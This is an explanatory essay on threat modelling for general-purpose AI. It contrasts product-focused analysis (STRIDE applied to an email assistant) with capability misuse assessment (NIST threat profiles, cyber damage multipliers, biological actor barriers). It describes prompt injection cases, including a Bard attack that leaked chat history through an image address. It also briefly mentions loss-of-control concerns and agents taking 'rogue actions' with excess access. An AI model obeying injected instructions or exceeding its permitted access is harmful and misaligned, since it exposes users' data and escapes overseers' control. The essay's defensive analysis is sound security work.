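# Threat modelling for AI capabilities that no product yet offers

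## Threat models, AI capabilities and the products built on them

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause which harm, what steps they would take, and what obstacles they would face. Engineers at Microsoft were writing about threats to their products by 1999, and the practice has since spread through the software industry. Before building something, a team works out how someone might attack it and changes the design while that is still easy to do. The adversary, or threat actor, is the person, group or state assumed to be trying to cause harm.

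Threat modelling that starts from a product is poorly suited to general-purpose AI models. A model that a company buys for one job can do many others, some of them dangerous, and an adversary may use those abilities against people who have never used the model or any product that contains it. How to assess that danger when there is no product to examine is disputed.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, defines the practice as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The manifesto poses four questions, and Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains the purpose of each. "What are we working on?" usually produces a diagram of how data moves through the system, though any sketch will do if it gets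 the team talking about the same thing. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, to avoid arguments over what counts as a threat. "What are we going to do about it?" can be answered by removing a risk, reducing it, passing it to someone else or accepting it. Finally, the team asks whether it did a good job, which covers both how well the exercise worked and how much effort it took.

Shostack also points out that people always model threats from some perspective, and do it better when they state which. The developers of a mobile app consider threats to the app, and the team that runs the server behind it considers threats to the server. This works well when the possible victims own or use what one of the teams is building, but it makes nobody responsible for considering harm to anyone else.

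### Model, harness, safeguards, application

An imaginary company sells an email assistant that reads a customer's inbox, drafts replies and puts meetings in the calendar. The company rents its model from an AI developer, and it chose one with strong coding ability because the assistant sorts mail by writing small scripts. The same model can find security flaws in a web server's source code if asked to, although the assistant doesn't offer this as a feature.

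Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the model, the harness, the safeguards and the application. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. Its raw capability is what it can do when someone prompts and equips it well, whether or not any product offers it. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In the email assistant, the harness fetches messages and runs the sorting scripts. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, screening requests with a classifier (a separate program that flags suspicious ones), or restricting who gets access. The application is the product, with its purpose, interface, users and limits.

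In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that a general-purpose language model from their employer, the AI developer Anthropic, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. In one test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the test. These are a developer's figures for its own model, but Britain's AI Security Institute also found an improvement in separate controlled tests, where the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when given explicit direction and network access.

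Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same gains make the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. So when the email company upgrades to a better coding model, the new model may well also be better at finding flaws, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

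A model's raw capability is hard to measure directly. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from very capable AI, sets the target for elicitation at the level of ability that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with comparable effort. The paper concedes that elicitation has no clear stopping point, since some further improvement is always possible.

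### How a capability can exist without exposure

Several kinds of barrier can keep users from accessing a capability that a model already has, and each kind fails in a different way.

The email assistant does not offer the capability, and the customer sees only an inbox and a reply button. But the limit is in the product, and the model's developer may also rent the model to others through a plainer interface with no inbox.

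In other cases, the model has the capability and only safeguards keep the product from offering it. In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic reported happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos 5. It repeated the arrangement in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model.

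The classifier is therefore weaker evidence of the model's safety than it seems. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards institute, bases its scope on what the model can do. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model that performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to public safety, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The term still applies when the developer ships the model with safeguards that block the unsafe ability.

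A developer may also keep a model inside the company. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview before any customer did. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, highlights a 24-hour review that Anthropic added before letting the model act as an agent more widely within the company. Anthropic says the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, during monitored internal use. An outsider who examined only products would have had nothing to study during the weeks of internal use before release.

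The last possibility is that nobody has yet built the harness. A harness can greatly improve performance. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers raised performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, by up to 20 times by letting a model use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques. A harness can also be simple. To hunt for flaws, Carlini and colleagues used an isolated environment containing the program, an existing coding tool and a paragraph of instructions. Newer models may also need less of a harness. In a harmless example from Anthropic, its earlier models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with a harness that supplied extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone. An assessment based on the lack of a harness can therefore go out of date when a new model no longer needs one.

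### Attacking the system, or using the model

In application threat modelling, analysts look for ways someone could attack the email assistant. A likely attack is prompt injection, in which a stranger sends the customer a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends private mail to the stranger. Existing methods do find such problems. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three threat-modelling techniques on software that includes generative AI. Their coverage was strongest for threats that arrive through inputs and interaction with the model, such as prompt injection and poisoning (corrupting the data or the model itself).

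*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a formal version of the same outlook. It classifies an adversary by position (an outsider, a user with limited rights, or someone who can tamper with a supplier's components), knowledge of the system, persistence, and goal. The goal may be to extract private data, alter the agent's behaviour, or disrupt its operation. All of these harm the system, and the assets at risk belong to its owner and users.

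Suppose a criminal gains access to the same model, uses it to find a flaw in the code of a program that hospitals run, and exploits the flaw to lock a hospital out of its records. The email company has lost no data. Its assistant worked normally throughout, and the criminal may never have opened it. The victims are patients who don't know the model exists.

Capability threat modelling deals with this second story, which Shah and colleagues classify as misuse because the user is the adversary and acts against the developer's wishes. In their account, modelling the threat means describing the actors and their motives, what the model would let them do, the most plausible pathways to harm and the expected damage. A developer can then set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving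 cyber defenders preferential access to AI, has a similar list and adds the real-world feasibility and cost of misuse.

An AI model's abilities are only part of a threat model. NIST notes that harm to the public often depends on a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with a few of them while others need physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. The bottleneck is the step that most limits how many actors succeed, or how often, so a model that speeds up every other step may add little risk.

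*Strategy for threat modeling AI*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes the two kinds of work in practitioners' terms, listing AI for business value and AI for offence as separate scenarios. It criticises much published guidance for being unclear about which one it addresses. The email assistant falls under business value, and the attack on the hospital falls under offence.

| | Application threat modelling | Capability threat modelling |
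|---|---|---|
| Object of study | One product: its parts, data flows and permissions | What the model can do when well prompted and equipped, in any product or none |
| Adversary | Someone who attacks the system | Someone who uses the model as a tool |
| Victim | The system's owner and users | Anyone, including strangers to the model |
| Evidence available | Designs, code, logs, attempts to break into the product | Capability tests, experience with similar models, expert judgement, past attacks |
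| Moment of assessment | From design onwards, with each change to the product | Before training, then through development and release |

An application threat model and a capability threat model can cover the same incident. A user who gets the email assistant to look for flaws in someone else's software has both altered the assistant's behaviour and misused a capability. The email company can stop once it has fixed the assistant, but someone assessing the capability still has to ask where else the adversary could get the model.

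The differences in the table's evidence and timing rows cause most of the practical trouble. An application team has a design to look at, and later a working product that it can pay people to attack. NIST wants developers to list a model's likely misuses before they train it, when there is nothing to test and they must rely on forecasts. Once the model exists, NIST suggests testing it without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a downstream system. A developer who does this for the email assistant's model can tell whether the model is unable to do something, refuses to do it, or lacks the product feature it would need. Some questions require tests with people, such as an uplift study, which is an experiment comparing people who do a task with a model's help and people who do it without.

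### Four views and three questions

People can accept everything above and still disagree about where an assessment should begin.

- Start from the application, on the ground that a danger becomes definite enough to assess only when a product gives the model users, inputs and limits.
- Start from the adversary: ask who wants to do harm and which of their steps the model would ease, and record the answers in threat profiles, NIST's unit of analysis, which cover the actor, the malicious task, the use of the model and the route to harm.
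- Measure proxies for the missing application, either proxy tasks (safe or simpler tasks that stand in for the harmful one) or the record of proxy models (similar models already in use).
- Count only the harm the model adds, its marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the risk with the tools adversaries already have.

An assessor can combine these approaches, and NIST draws on all of them. But an assessor may have to choose between them when time and money are short, or when they give different answers about the same model. For example, one assessor might pass the email assistant after reviewing the product, another might find that its model is alarmingly good at finding flaws, and a third might reply that criminals already have tools just as good.

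Much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions. The first is whether adversaries can reach a capability that no product offers. If they seldom can, examining products will catch most of the danger, but if they can do it easily, a clean product review is little evidence that the model is safe. The second is whether results on proxies predict real-world harm. A model that scores high on a safe substitute may still fail at the real task, and a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. The third is whether real attacks match the profiles people wrote in advance. Starting from the adversary is much less useful if nobody described the adversaries who actually attack.

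## The case for starting from the application

People who start from the application mostly come from security or safety engineering, fields that have always reviewed particular systems doing particular jobs. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this approach "downstream" safety. To assess a self-driving car, a downstream engineer asks about road layout, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" work examines a large model apart from any specific application, for instance to find out whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

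People who prefer to start from the application have a method that works well once there is a product to examine, and they don't usually deny that a model can help criminals.

### The method, applied to the email assistant

In SE Radio's *Episode 416 Adam Shostack on Threat Modeling* (2020), Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known textbook on threat modelling, recommended starting from the software rather than from the assets or the threats.

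The email company's team therefore begins by drawing a map of where data goes. Messages arrive from the internet in the customer's inbox. The harness sends them, along with the customer's request, to the model on the developer's servers, and the model returns text. The harness turns that text into draft replies, calendar entries and sorting scripts, and the scripts run on the company's own machines.

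Next the team marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where data passes between people or components that should not fully trust each other. One surrounds the inbox, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Another lies between the company and the model's developer, because customers' private mail crosses it. The team also needs one between the model and the machine that runs its scripts. This boundary is easy to forget because the model feels like part of the product.

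The team then works through the diagram with STRIDE, a checklist that takes its name from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger forges a message from the customer's manager |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Hidden text in a message changes the sorting script that the model writes |
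| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | A customer disputes a reply, and the logs don't show who approved it |
| Information disclosure | Letting private data out | The assistant copies private mail into a message to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Someone sends thousands of very long messages and uses up the company's model budget |
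| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A sender with no account gets the assistant to act with the customer's permissions |

The team ranks these threats, usually by likelihood and damage. Prompt injection is clearly first here, because the attacker only has to send one email and the attack combines tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege.

Google's Bard chatbot had the same weakness. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, describes an attack in which a malicious document contained instructions for the model to display an image from the attacker's site. The image's address included the user's chat history, so loading the image sent the history to the attacker.

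Finally, the team chooses controls. Brauchler advises against relying on a second model to watch the first, since a determined attacker can get past both, and suggests splitting the work between two models. One takes the customer's orders and never reads the mail. When the customer wants a summary, this model writes a placeholder, and ordinary code passes the messages to the other model, which can't send or delete anything. The code then replaces the placeholder with the summary. A malicious message can spoil the summary but do little else. The email company would lose some features, though, because an assistant that puts meetings in the calendar has to act on what the messages contain.

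This is good work, and the company should do it. But the team could spend a week on it without finding the attack on the hospital, because neither the criminal nor the hospital appears in the diagram. To include them, the team would have to diagram the developer's whole service and everything its users might attack, rather than just the email assistant.

### Adapting the method to AI

Several groups have extended application threat modelling to cover AI. The most detailed attempt, *Threat Modeling for AI* by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), starts from assets, the things that need protecting. It lists eight types: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of that validation, and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training and design).

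Security engineers traditionally ask whether an attacker can break an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide confidentiality and integrity into finer levels. For confidentiality, an adversary may be able to read all of an asset, read part of it, infer something about it, or only observe when the system uses it. For integrity, an adversary may be able to change anything, make limited changes, influence the asset indirectly, or "contribute", which means adding data without being able to read what is already there.

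Contributing, which means adding text that the model will read, is the ability that matters most for the email assistant. A stranger can do this by emailing the customer, even without being able to read the inbox, and that is enough for a prompt injection. The traditional categories have no good name for this ability.

The finer scale also lets analysts match attacks to products mechanically. For each known attack, they record once the minimum abilities it requires. Suppose an advertiser wants to get a forbidden image past a filter by planting a backdoor. The advertiser must be able to add marked examples to the filter's training data and put the same mark on the image submitted later. The analysts also list the abilities an adversary could gain over each asset in their own product. If that list meets every requirement of an attack, the attack is in scope. When someone invents a new attack,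 the analysts list its requirements and compare them with the existing product list, without analysing the product again.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate this with a company's document-search system and an agent that writes Rust code. In one scenario, an attacker publishes a malicious package with the same name as a company's internal package. The agent adds the name to a project without specifying where to fetch the package, and the build tool downloads the attacker's version. These worked examples don't measure whether analysts find more threats this way.

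Most companies rent or download their models, so the method also covers assets that come from outside. The analysts record their assumptions about the asset and justify them by its recorded history, its producer's reputation, or how much it has been studied. This evidence helps show whether someone has tampered with the model, so a genuine model from a reputable developer will pass even if it is very good at finding flaws in hospital software.

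Brauchler gives an AI model three roles in an application's threat model. It is an asset, because attackers may want to steal it, extract the secrets in its instructions or use up its computing time. It may also serve as a control, for instance when it screens another model's output. Finally, it is a potential threat actor, because anyone who can feed it text can influence what it does, so designers should deny it any access they would deny an attacker. Brauchler wants to protect the application from its own model, whereas the hospital needs protection from somebody else's use of one, so this approach differs from capability threat modelling despite sounding similar.

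Practitioners also rely on shared catalogues such as ATLAS, in which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, arranges techniques for attacking AI systems by stage, from reconnaissance to impact. A defender takes an attack and checks whether the product would allow each step. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that this requires the defender to do new work for every attack and to see inside systems it only rents, but they recommend using both approaches together. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, ATLAS is more useful to companies that call or operate a language model than to those that train one.

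OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second. In December 2025, OWASP added a separate list for AI agents, which ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals first.

Google's *Risks*, one such catalogue, has fifteen entries, and the email company would recognise many of them, including prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure, insecure output, and "rogue actions" by agents with too much access. None is devoted to a user who uses a working model to harm a third party. The closest is a line under insecure output about someone requesting a phishing email, where the remedy is for the company that built the product to check the model's output.

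### Does a model have a risk level of its own?

Supporters of the application view can concede this gap but reply that it is unavoidable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe is meaningless without specifying a context.

The main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, and it could be an ordinary office email. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A developer who wanted the model to refuse all phishing requests would have to make it refuse to write emails.

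Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a model that never helped such a person would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

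They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model can't detect whether the person depicted consented.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. By the same reasoning, the vendor of the hospital's software should protect it, and that vendor can draw a diagram of the software for the threat model.

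This is a convincing argument about refusals. A model that sees one request at a time often can't tell a defender from a criminal, and better training won't supply the missing facts. But an assessor needs to know how much the model would help a criminal who had it, and answering that doesn't require the model to recognise criminals. The hospital's vendor needs the answer too, because its own threat model will list "attacker finds a flaw in our code" without showing whether finding one has just become much easier.

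Narayanan and Kapoor in fact ask for this kind of assessment. They want red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to give early warning of what adversaries can do with the best models. They suggest testing whether AI can automate a whole attack: gathering information from social media, writing the phishing email, taking over the account, removing the data and hiding the traces. This test makes sense even if no product offers that capability.

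They also want outsiders to run the tests, since a developer that built a powerful attack pipeline would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that can be used for attacks. Developers do have this incentive to avoid such tests, but it has not always stopped them. Carlini and colleagues published their exploit results for Mythos Preview while working for its developer.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more modestly that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. Anthropic's two versions of one model fit this well. Restricting Claude Mythos 5 to chosen defenders is a measure outside the model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would like. But a developer can know that a model needs this restriction only by finding out what it can do.

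### Hazard analysis without an operating context

Safety engineers have a more technical reason for wanting an application first. A hazard analysis lists the conditions under which a system could cause harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this is "intractable" for general-purpose models because they have too many applications, each with its own risks.

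Khlaaf's remedy is to extend the operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars, to AI in general. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as a motorway in clear weather. Khlaaf's version has categories for the application, the people involved, the ways harm could occur, the protected groups it might affect and the assets at stake. Developers would then assess each intended use separately. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Trail of Bits (2023), the security firm that published the paper, also argued in a response to the US government that there can be no AI accountability or regulation without a defined context.

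Khlaaf also distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Khlaaf therefore considers threat modelling a poor tool for measuring the harm an AI system might do to others. So a leading advocate of a defined context agrees that STRIDE, the usual security method, would miss the harm to the hospital, and proposes a safety method instead.

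A year earlier, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) had already tried that method without a defined application. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, they analysed Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code. Their reference system was the Codex API, the plain interface through which customers could send requests to the model. This specified how people would access the model but almost nothing about what they would do with it.

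They then measured what Codex could do before assessing its risks, an order they admitted "may seem counter-intuitive". An ordinary risk assessment assumes engineers already know what a system can do and how it fails, but nobody yet knew this about language models. Codex could handle two or three related variables but did poorly with four or more, and with code that runs several processes at once. It could write a single function or module, but not a system as large as the software for an aircraft.

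The team also needed new definitions of harm, because the standard severity categories left out harms such as radicalisation and discrimination. They graded each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), with the test results informing the second grade. The two grades together determined what management should do.

One of their sample hazards closely resembles the hospital case. A hostile state or political group uses Codex to help build a weapons or aerospace system, and the victims are civilians and soldiers who have nothing to do with the API. The team graded this 1E: catastrophic, but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow and tightly specified tasks. Under their scheme, a 1E risk is acceptable after management review. By contrast, they graded Codex's tendency to add bugs to already buggy code as 2B, which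 is unacceptable until someone deals with it.

So a hazard analysis can cover misuse that no product offers, but its grades depend on the evidence behind them. The E grade was based on what Codex could do at the time. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk might increase as the model advanced, and proposed evaluating its capabilities continuously to catch any increase. The tests also measured only the model, so they could not show how many groups wanted to build such a weapon or what else those groups lacked.

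By 2023, Khlaaf thought the earlier framework left it unclear how to apply the analysis across many applications, and that its sources of hazard were too general to guide a systematic search. Both criticisms seem fair, but Khlaaf's new framework keeps the old definitions of severity and harm and adds the operating context that a general model lacks.

This argument is weakest in its comparison with aircraft. Authorities can ground an uncertified aircraft if an airline breaks the rules by flying it, but a criminal who builds a harness at home doesn't apply for certification. An adversary also has no reason to stay within the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the designers want the system to work.

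Assessors who wait until companies have chosen their applications also start too late, because the developer has by then released the model to those companies, and perhaps to the criminal as well. The 2022 team avoided this delay by choosing a reference system to assess. A developer can do the same before release with several imagined uses, including hostile ones. The assessment loses some of the precision that Khlaaf wants, but the developer gets the results in time to change the release.

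In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and West (2025) repeat Khlaaf's earlier complaint that nobody specifies the precise intended application. They also discuss who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, in line with the risks of everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should supply such estimates and leave the decision to others. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both supply the estimates and make the decision.

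This is a serious criticism of capability thresholds that developers set for themselves, but it isn't a reason to start from the application. A legislature setting the limit would still need to estimate how much the model adds to the danger, and some of that danger lies outside every intended application.

### The trouble with imagining attackers

Shostack has long distrusted the obvious way to list threats without starting from a product, which is to think like an attacker. *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that most people have no idea how attackers spend their day or approach a problem. Shostack compares the advice to telling someone to think like a professional chef, when most people couldn't plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour. Shostack has engineers start from their software's design instead, because they know it. Shostack's textbook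 adds that thinking like an attacker "may lead you to focus on the wrong threats", according to IAPP's review, *Threat Modeling*.

Shostack shows the same distrust in his writing on AI. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, he mocks guidance that tells readers to estimate how likely an attack is when they may know no more about it than the people who wrote the guidance.

John Kelsey, a former security consultant, commented on the 2008 post that designers tend to like their systems and spend their time on reasons why an attack would fail. Kelsey had often found major problems by sitting down with a designer and asking "why can't I do X?" The designer usually had all the information needed to find them but had not looked. Kelsey also thought designers must learn what tools and resources an attacker is likely to have. A model that finds flaws is one of those tools, and the email company's diagram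 doesn't show who has it.

Shostack concedes part of this in a later post, *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*. He accepts that defenders should pay attention to what real attackers do, and denies only that they must imagine themselves as attackers.

The advice to begin with the design also assumes that a design exists. Someone assessing a new model before release has no data flows to draw, so they can only choose between a poor list of threats and a better one. Shostack's objection is strong against a list brainstormed in an afternoon, but much weaker against one based on records of past attacks and tests of the model, and written in a fixed form, such as NIST's threat profiles, so that other people can check and correct it.

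## The case for starting from the adversary

Misuse requires somebody who wants to do harm, and such people differ in what they want, what they can already do and what they can afford. Assessors who start from the adversary ask about these people before they ask about the model. In the hospital case, they begin with the criminal and may never mention the email company.

NIST's draft guidelines of January 2025 set out this method step by step. An earlier draft from July 2024 drew comments from more than 70 experts. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft added two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. These appendices contain most of the detail about adversaries. The comment period closed in March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since, though it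 has published later documents in the same series on other subjects.

### Writing a threat profile

NIST wants each threat profile to break the malicious task into a chain of smaller tasks and mark where the model would help. The table does this for the attack on the hospital, with invented details.

| Part of the profile | Criminal gang | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A small group with ordinary skills that wants money | A government agency with expert staff and plenty of time |
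| Chain of tasks | Find a flaw in the hospital's software, break in, lock the records, collect a ransom | Find a flaw, break in, stay hidden for months, shut the hospital down in a crisis |
| Where the model helps | Finding the flaw, which the gang can't do alone | Finding more flaws, faster than the staff already do |
| Harm | Cancelled operations and a ransom payment | Patients without care during a national emergency |

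NIST notes that one capability may need several profiles, and gives the example of criminals and states automating the discovery of flaws. In the invented table, the gang cannot attack without the model, but the state can still do so more slowly. An assessor who asked only whether the model can find flaws would miss this difference, because the answer is the same for both.

NIST wants developers to base the profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion. It also wants them to record how they chose the profiles, why they think the list covers enough, and how they will add to it when new kinds of misuse appear. Anyone who knows about ransomware can then read a profile of a ransomware gang and point out any mistakes.

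The next step is to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. For the hospital, the developer would ask how many gangs exist, how many would attack a hospital, what tools they already have, and whether the hospital keeps backups that would let it recover without paying. The developer would then ask whether the model makes attacks cheaper, more frequent, larger or more effective. NIST accepts estimates in words or numbers, and asks developers to say where they are unsure.

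NIST also asks developers to compare their past predictions with what happened once similar models were in use. This is one of the most important parts of the procedure, because a developer who never checks old forecasts can't tell whether new ones are reliable. However, NIST limits the request to cases where the information is relevant and accessible, which weakens it.

A good profile changes what the developer tests. A gang attacking a copy of a program on its own computer can let the model fail a thousand times before it succeeds, while an intruder inside a closely watched network may get only one attempt. A model that succeeds 10% of the time could be very useful to the gang and nearly useless to the intruder, so the test score means little without a specified actor and task. The profile also determines whether to test the model working alone or helping a person, and how skilled that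 person should be.

The choice of safeguards depends on the adversary's profile too. Identity checks and limits on access may keep out an amateur. A state might steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and run the model without any safeguards. In its advice on biology, NIST says a developer may not need the highest level of protection for the weights unless its assessment identifies a risk from sophisticated, well-resourced actors. A mistake in the list of actors can therefore lead the developer to choose the wrong safeguards.

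### Biology: many barriers and few past attacks

For chemical and biological weapons, NIST separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from everyone else. It then describes three kinds of non-state actor:

- an organised violent group with several members, some money and perhaps access to a suitable facility
- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a doctorate in a relevant field
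- a lone actor or small group with little expertise and few resources.

An assessor rates each kind of actor on scientific skill, time, ability to get materials, and ability to use AI models well. AI skill needs its own rating because a trained biologist may be bad at getting around a model's safeguards or building tools for it, and a skilled programmer may never have worked in a laboratory.

NIST then asks which barriers the model could help each actor overcome. Technical barriers are scientific difficulties, including a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people normally pick up by doing the work. A model may lower these by giving detailed guidance and troubleshooting experiments. Operational barriers include the need for premises, equipment, money and staff, and suppliers' checks on their customers. A model can't provide a laboratory, but it may help someone work out how little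 they need or find substitutes for what they can't get.

Motivational barriers stop people from trying at all. The idea may not occur to them, the task may look hopeless, they may fear getting caught, or they may share the general horror of such weapons. NIST suggests a model could weaken some of these barriers by making a complicated process look manageable and reducing the need for collaborators. Fewer collaborators would presumably also mean fewer people who might back out or go to the police.

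A test of scientific knowledge won't detect this last kind of effect. A model could give someone the confidence to begin without the ability to finish, or provide technical help to someone who was never going to act on it. NIST suggests that uplift studies record changes in participants' confidence and motivation as well as their success. That is sensible, but the volunteers have not decided to hurt anyone, so a rise in their confidence may be weak evidence about people who have.

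The barriers also work in combination. NIST notes that an actor who overcomes the technical barriers but not the operational ones may still do only limited harm, so a model does not always help the least skilled actor most. A lone amateur who gains scientific guidance still lacks almost everything else, and an expert may not need the guidance. A group with money and premises but no scientist could be missing what the model provides.

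Developers are badly placed to judge how many such groups exist, so NIST proposes dividing the work. The developer knows what the model can do, and the government, which has access to sensitive information about threat actors and past incidents, can provide threat profiles and context. Experts can fill some of the remaining gaps through structured exercises such as the Delphi method, in which they make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. But NIST admits there is little historical data on chemical and biological attacks, which makes even the existing risk hard to estimate.

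Secrecy makes this worse. NIST suggests that developers publish their general method and broad categories of actor, but think carefully before sharing detailed scenarios, risk estimates or newly discovered routes to harm. This is reasonable, since a detailed profile could help the person it describes. But outsiders can then check only the outline, so writing the profile down loses much of its advantage in the field where the possible harm is greatest.

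### Cyber: three ways to enlarge an attack

Cyberattacks are common, and defenders have spent decades classifying the people behind them. NIST says developers usually can't predict how each attacker would use a model, but can't treat them all alike either, so it recommends grouping attackers who do similar things.

The main division is between hackers who work for states and criminals who want money. Assessors can divide both groups further by sophistication (whether they use previously unknown flaws and custom tools, or simpler methods and ready-made software) and by motive. One criminal may demand ransoms while another steals trade secrets, and a state may want to spy on a power company or sabotage it. NIST adds groups that sell other attackers flaws or access, "hacktivists" with political aims, and individuals who simply want to cause harm.

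A model can increase the damage these people do in three ways. Automation lets an attacker carry out more attacks with the same resources, for example by gathering public information about each victim. Attainment raises the chance that an attack succeeds, perhaps by letting a gang tailor an email to each employee when it previously had time only for a generic one. Accessibility lets more people attempt an attack, which might happen if a model could reliably coach a beginner through every stage.

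NIST turns these into a simple calculation. The assessor first estimates how much damage a type of attack does today, including indirect losses such as lost business and the cost of defences. The assessor then estimates how much a model would multiply that damage.

In NIST's example, a model automates work that takes 20% of an attacker's time, so the attacker can make 25% more attacks. A gang that spent ten hours on each attack, for instance, could make four in a forty-hour week. If the model cuts that to eight hours, the gang can make five. If everything else stays the same, the damage is 1.25 times the baseline, and the extra 0.25 is due to the model.

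The other two effects multiply in the same way. Suppose a hypothetical type of attack causes $10 million of damage a year. A model lets each attacker make 25% more attempts, raises the success rate from 4% to 5%, and increases the number of attackers from 100 to 120. The damage would nearly double, to $10 million × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.2 = $18.75 million, even though none of the three increases is larger than 25%.

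NIST warns that real effects are unlikely to be so simple. If attackers have already chosen the easiest victims, each extra attack will achieve less than the last. But cheaper attacks may also attract new attackers, and the total would then rise faster than calculated.

NIST recommends a different calculation for rare disasters because they don't cause regular damage that an assessor could multiply. Instead, the assessor estimates the harm from one event and multiplies it by how much the model increases the event's likelihood. Past attacks can suggest which events to consider. Several of the most costly involved worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, so NIST treats worms as a plausible high-impact scenario.

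### Finding the bottleneck

All these estimates depend on whether the model helps at a bottleneck, so NIST suggests looking for the steps that hold back a particular group or type of attack.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tried to do this systematically at Google DeepMind. They argue that the main cyber danger from advanced AI is that steps that have been slow, expensive or impossible for less skilled attackers could become much easier. Specialists can take months to find a previously unknown flaw, for instance. Ordinary tests show that a model can solve a certain puzzle, but not whether solving it reduces the time, money or skill needed for any real attack.

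Rodriguez and colleagues use a four-stage method. They began with Google's threat intelligence records of over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving more than 20 countries. They added expert advice, public databases of major incidents and reports from security companies. From this they chose a "basket" of typical attacks, such as phishing campaigns, whose price they want to track in the way economists track a basket of goods to measure inflation.

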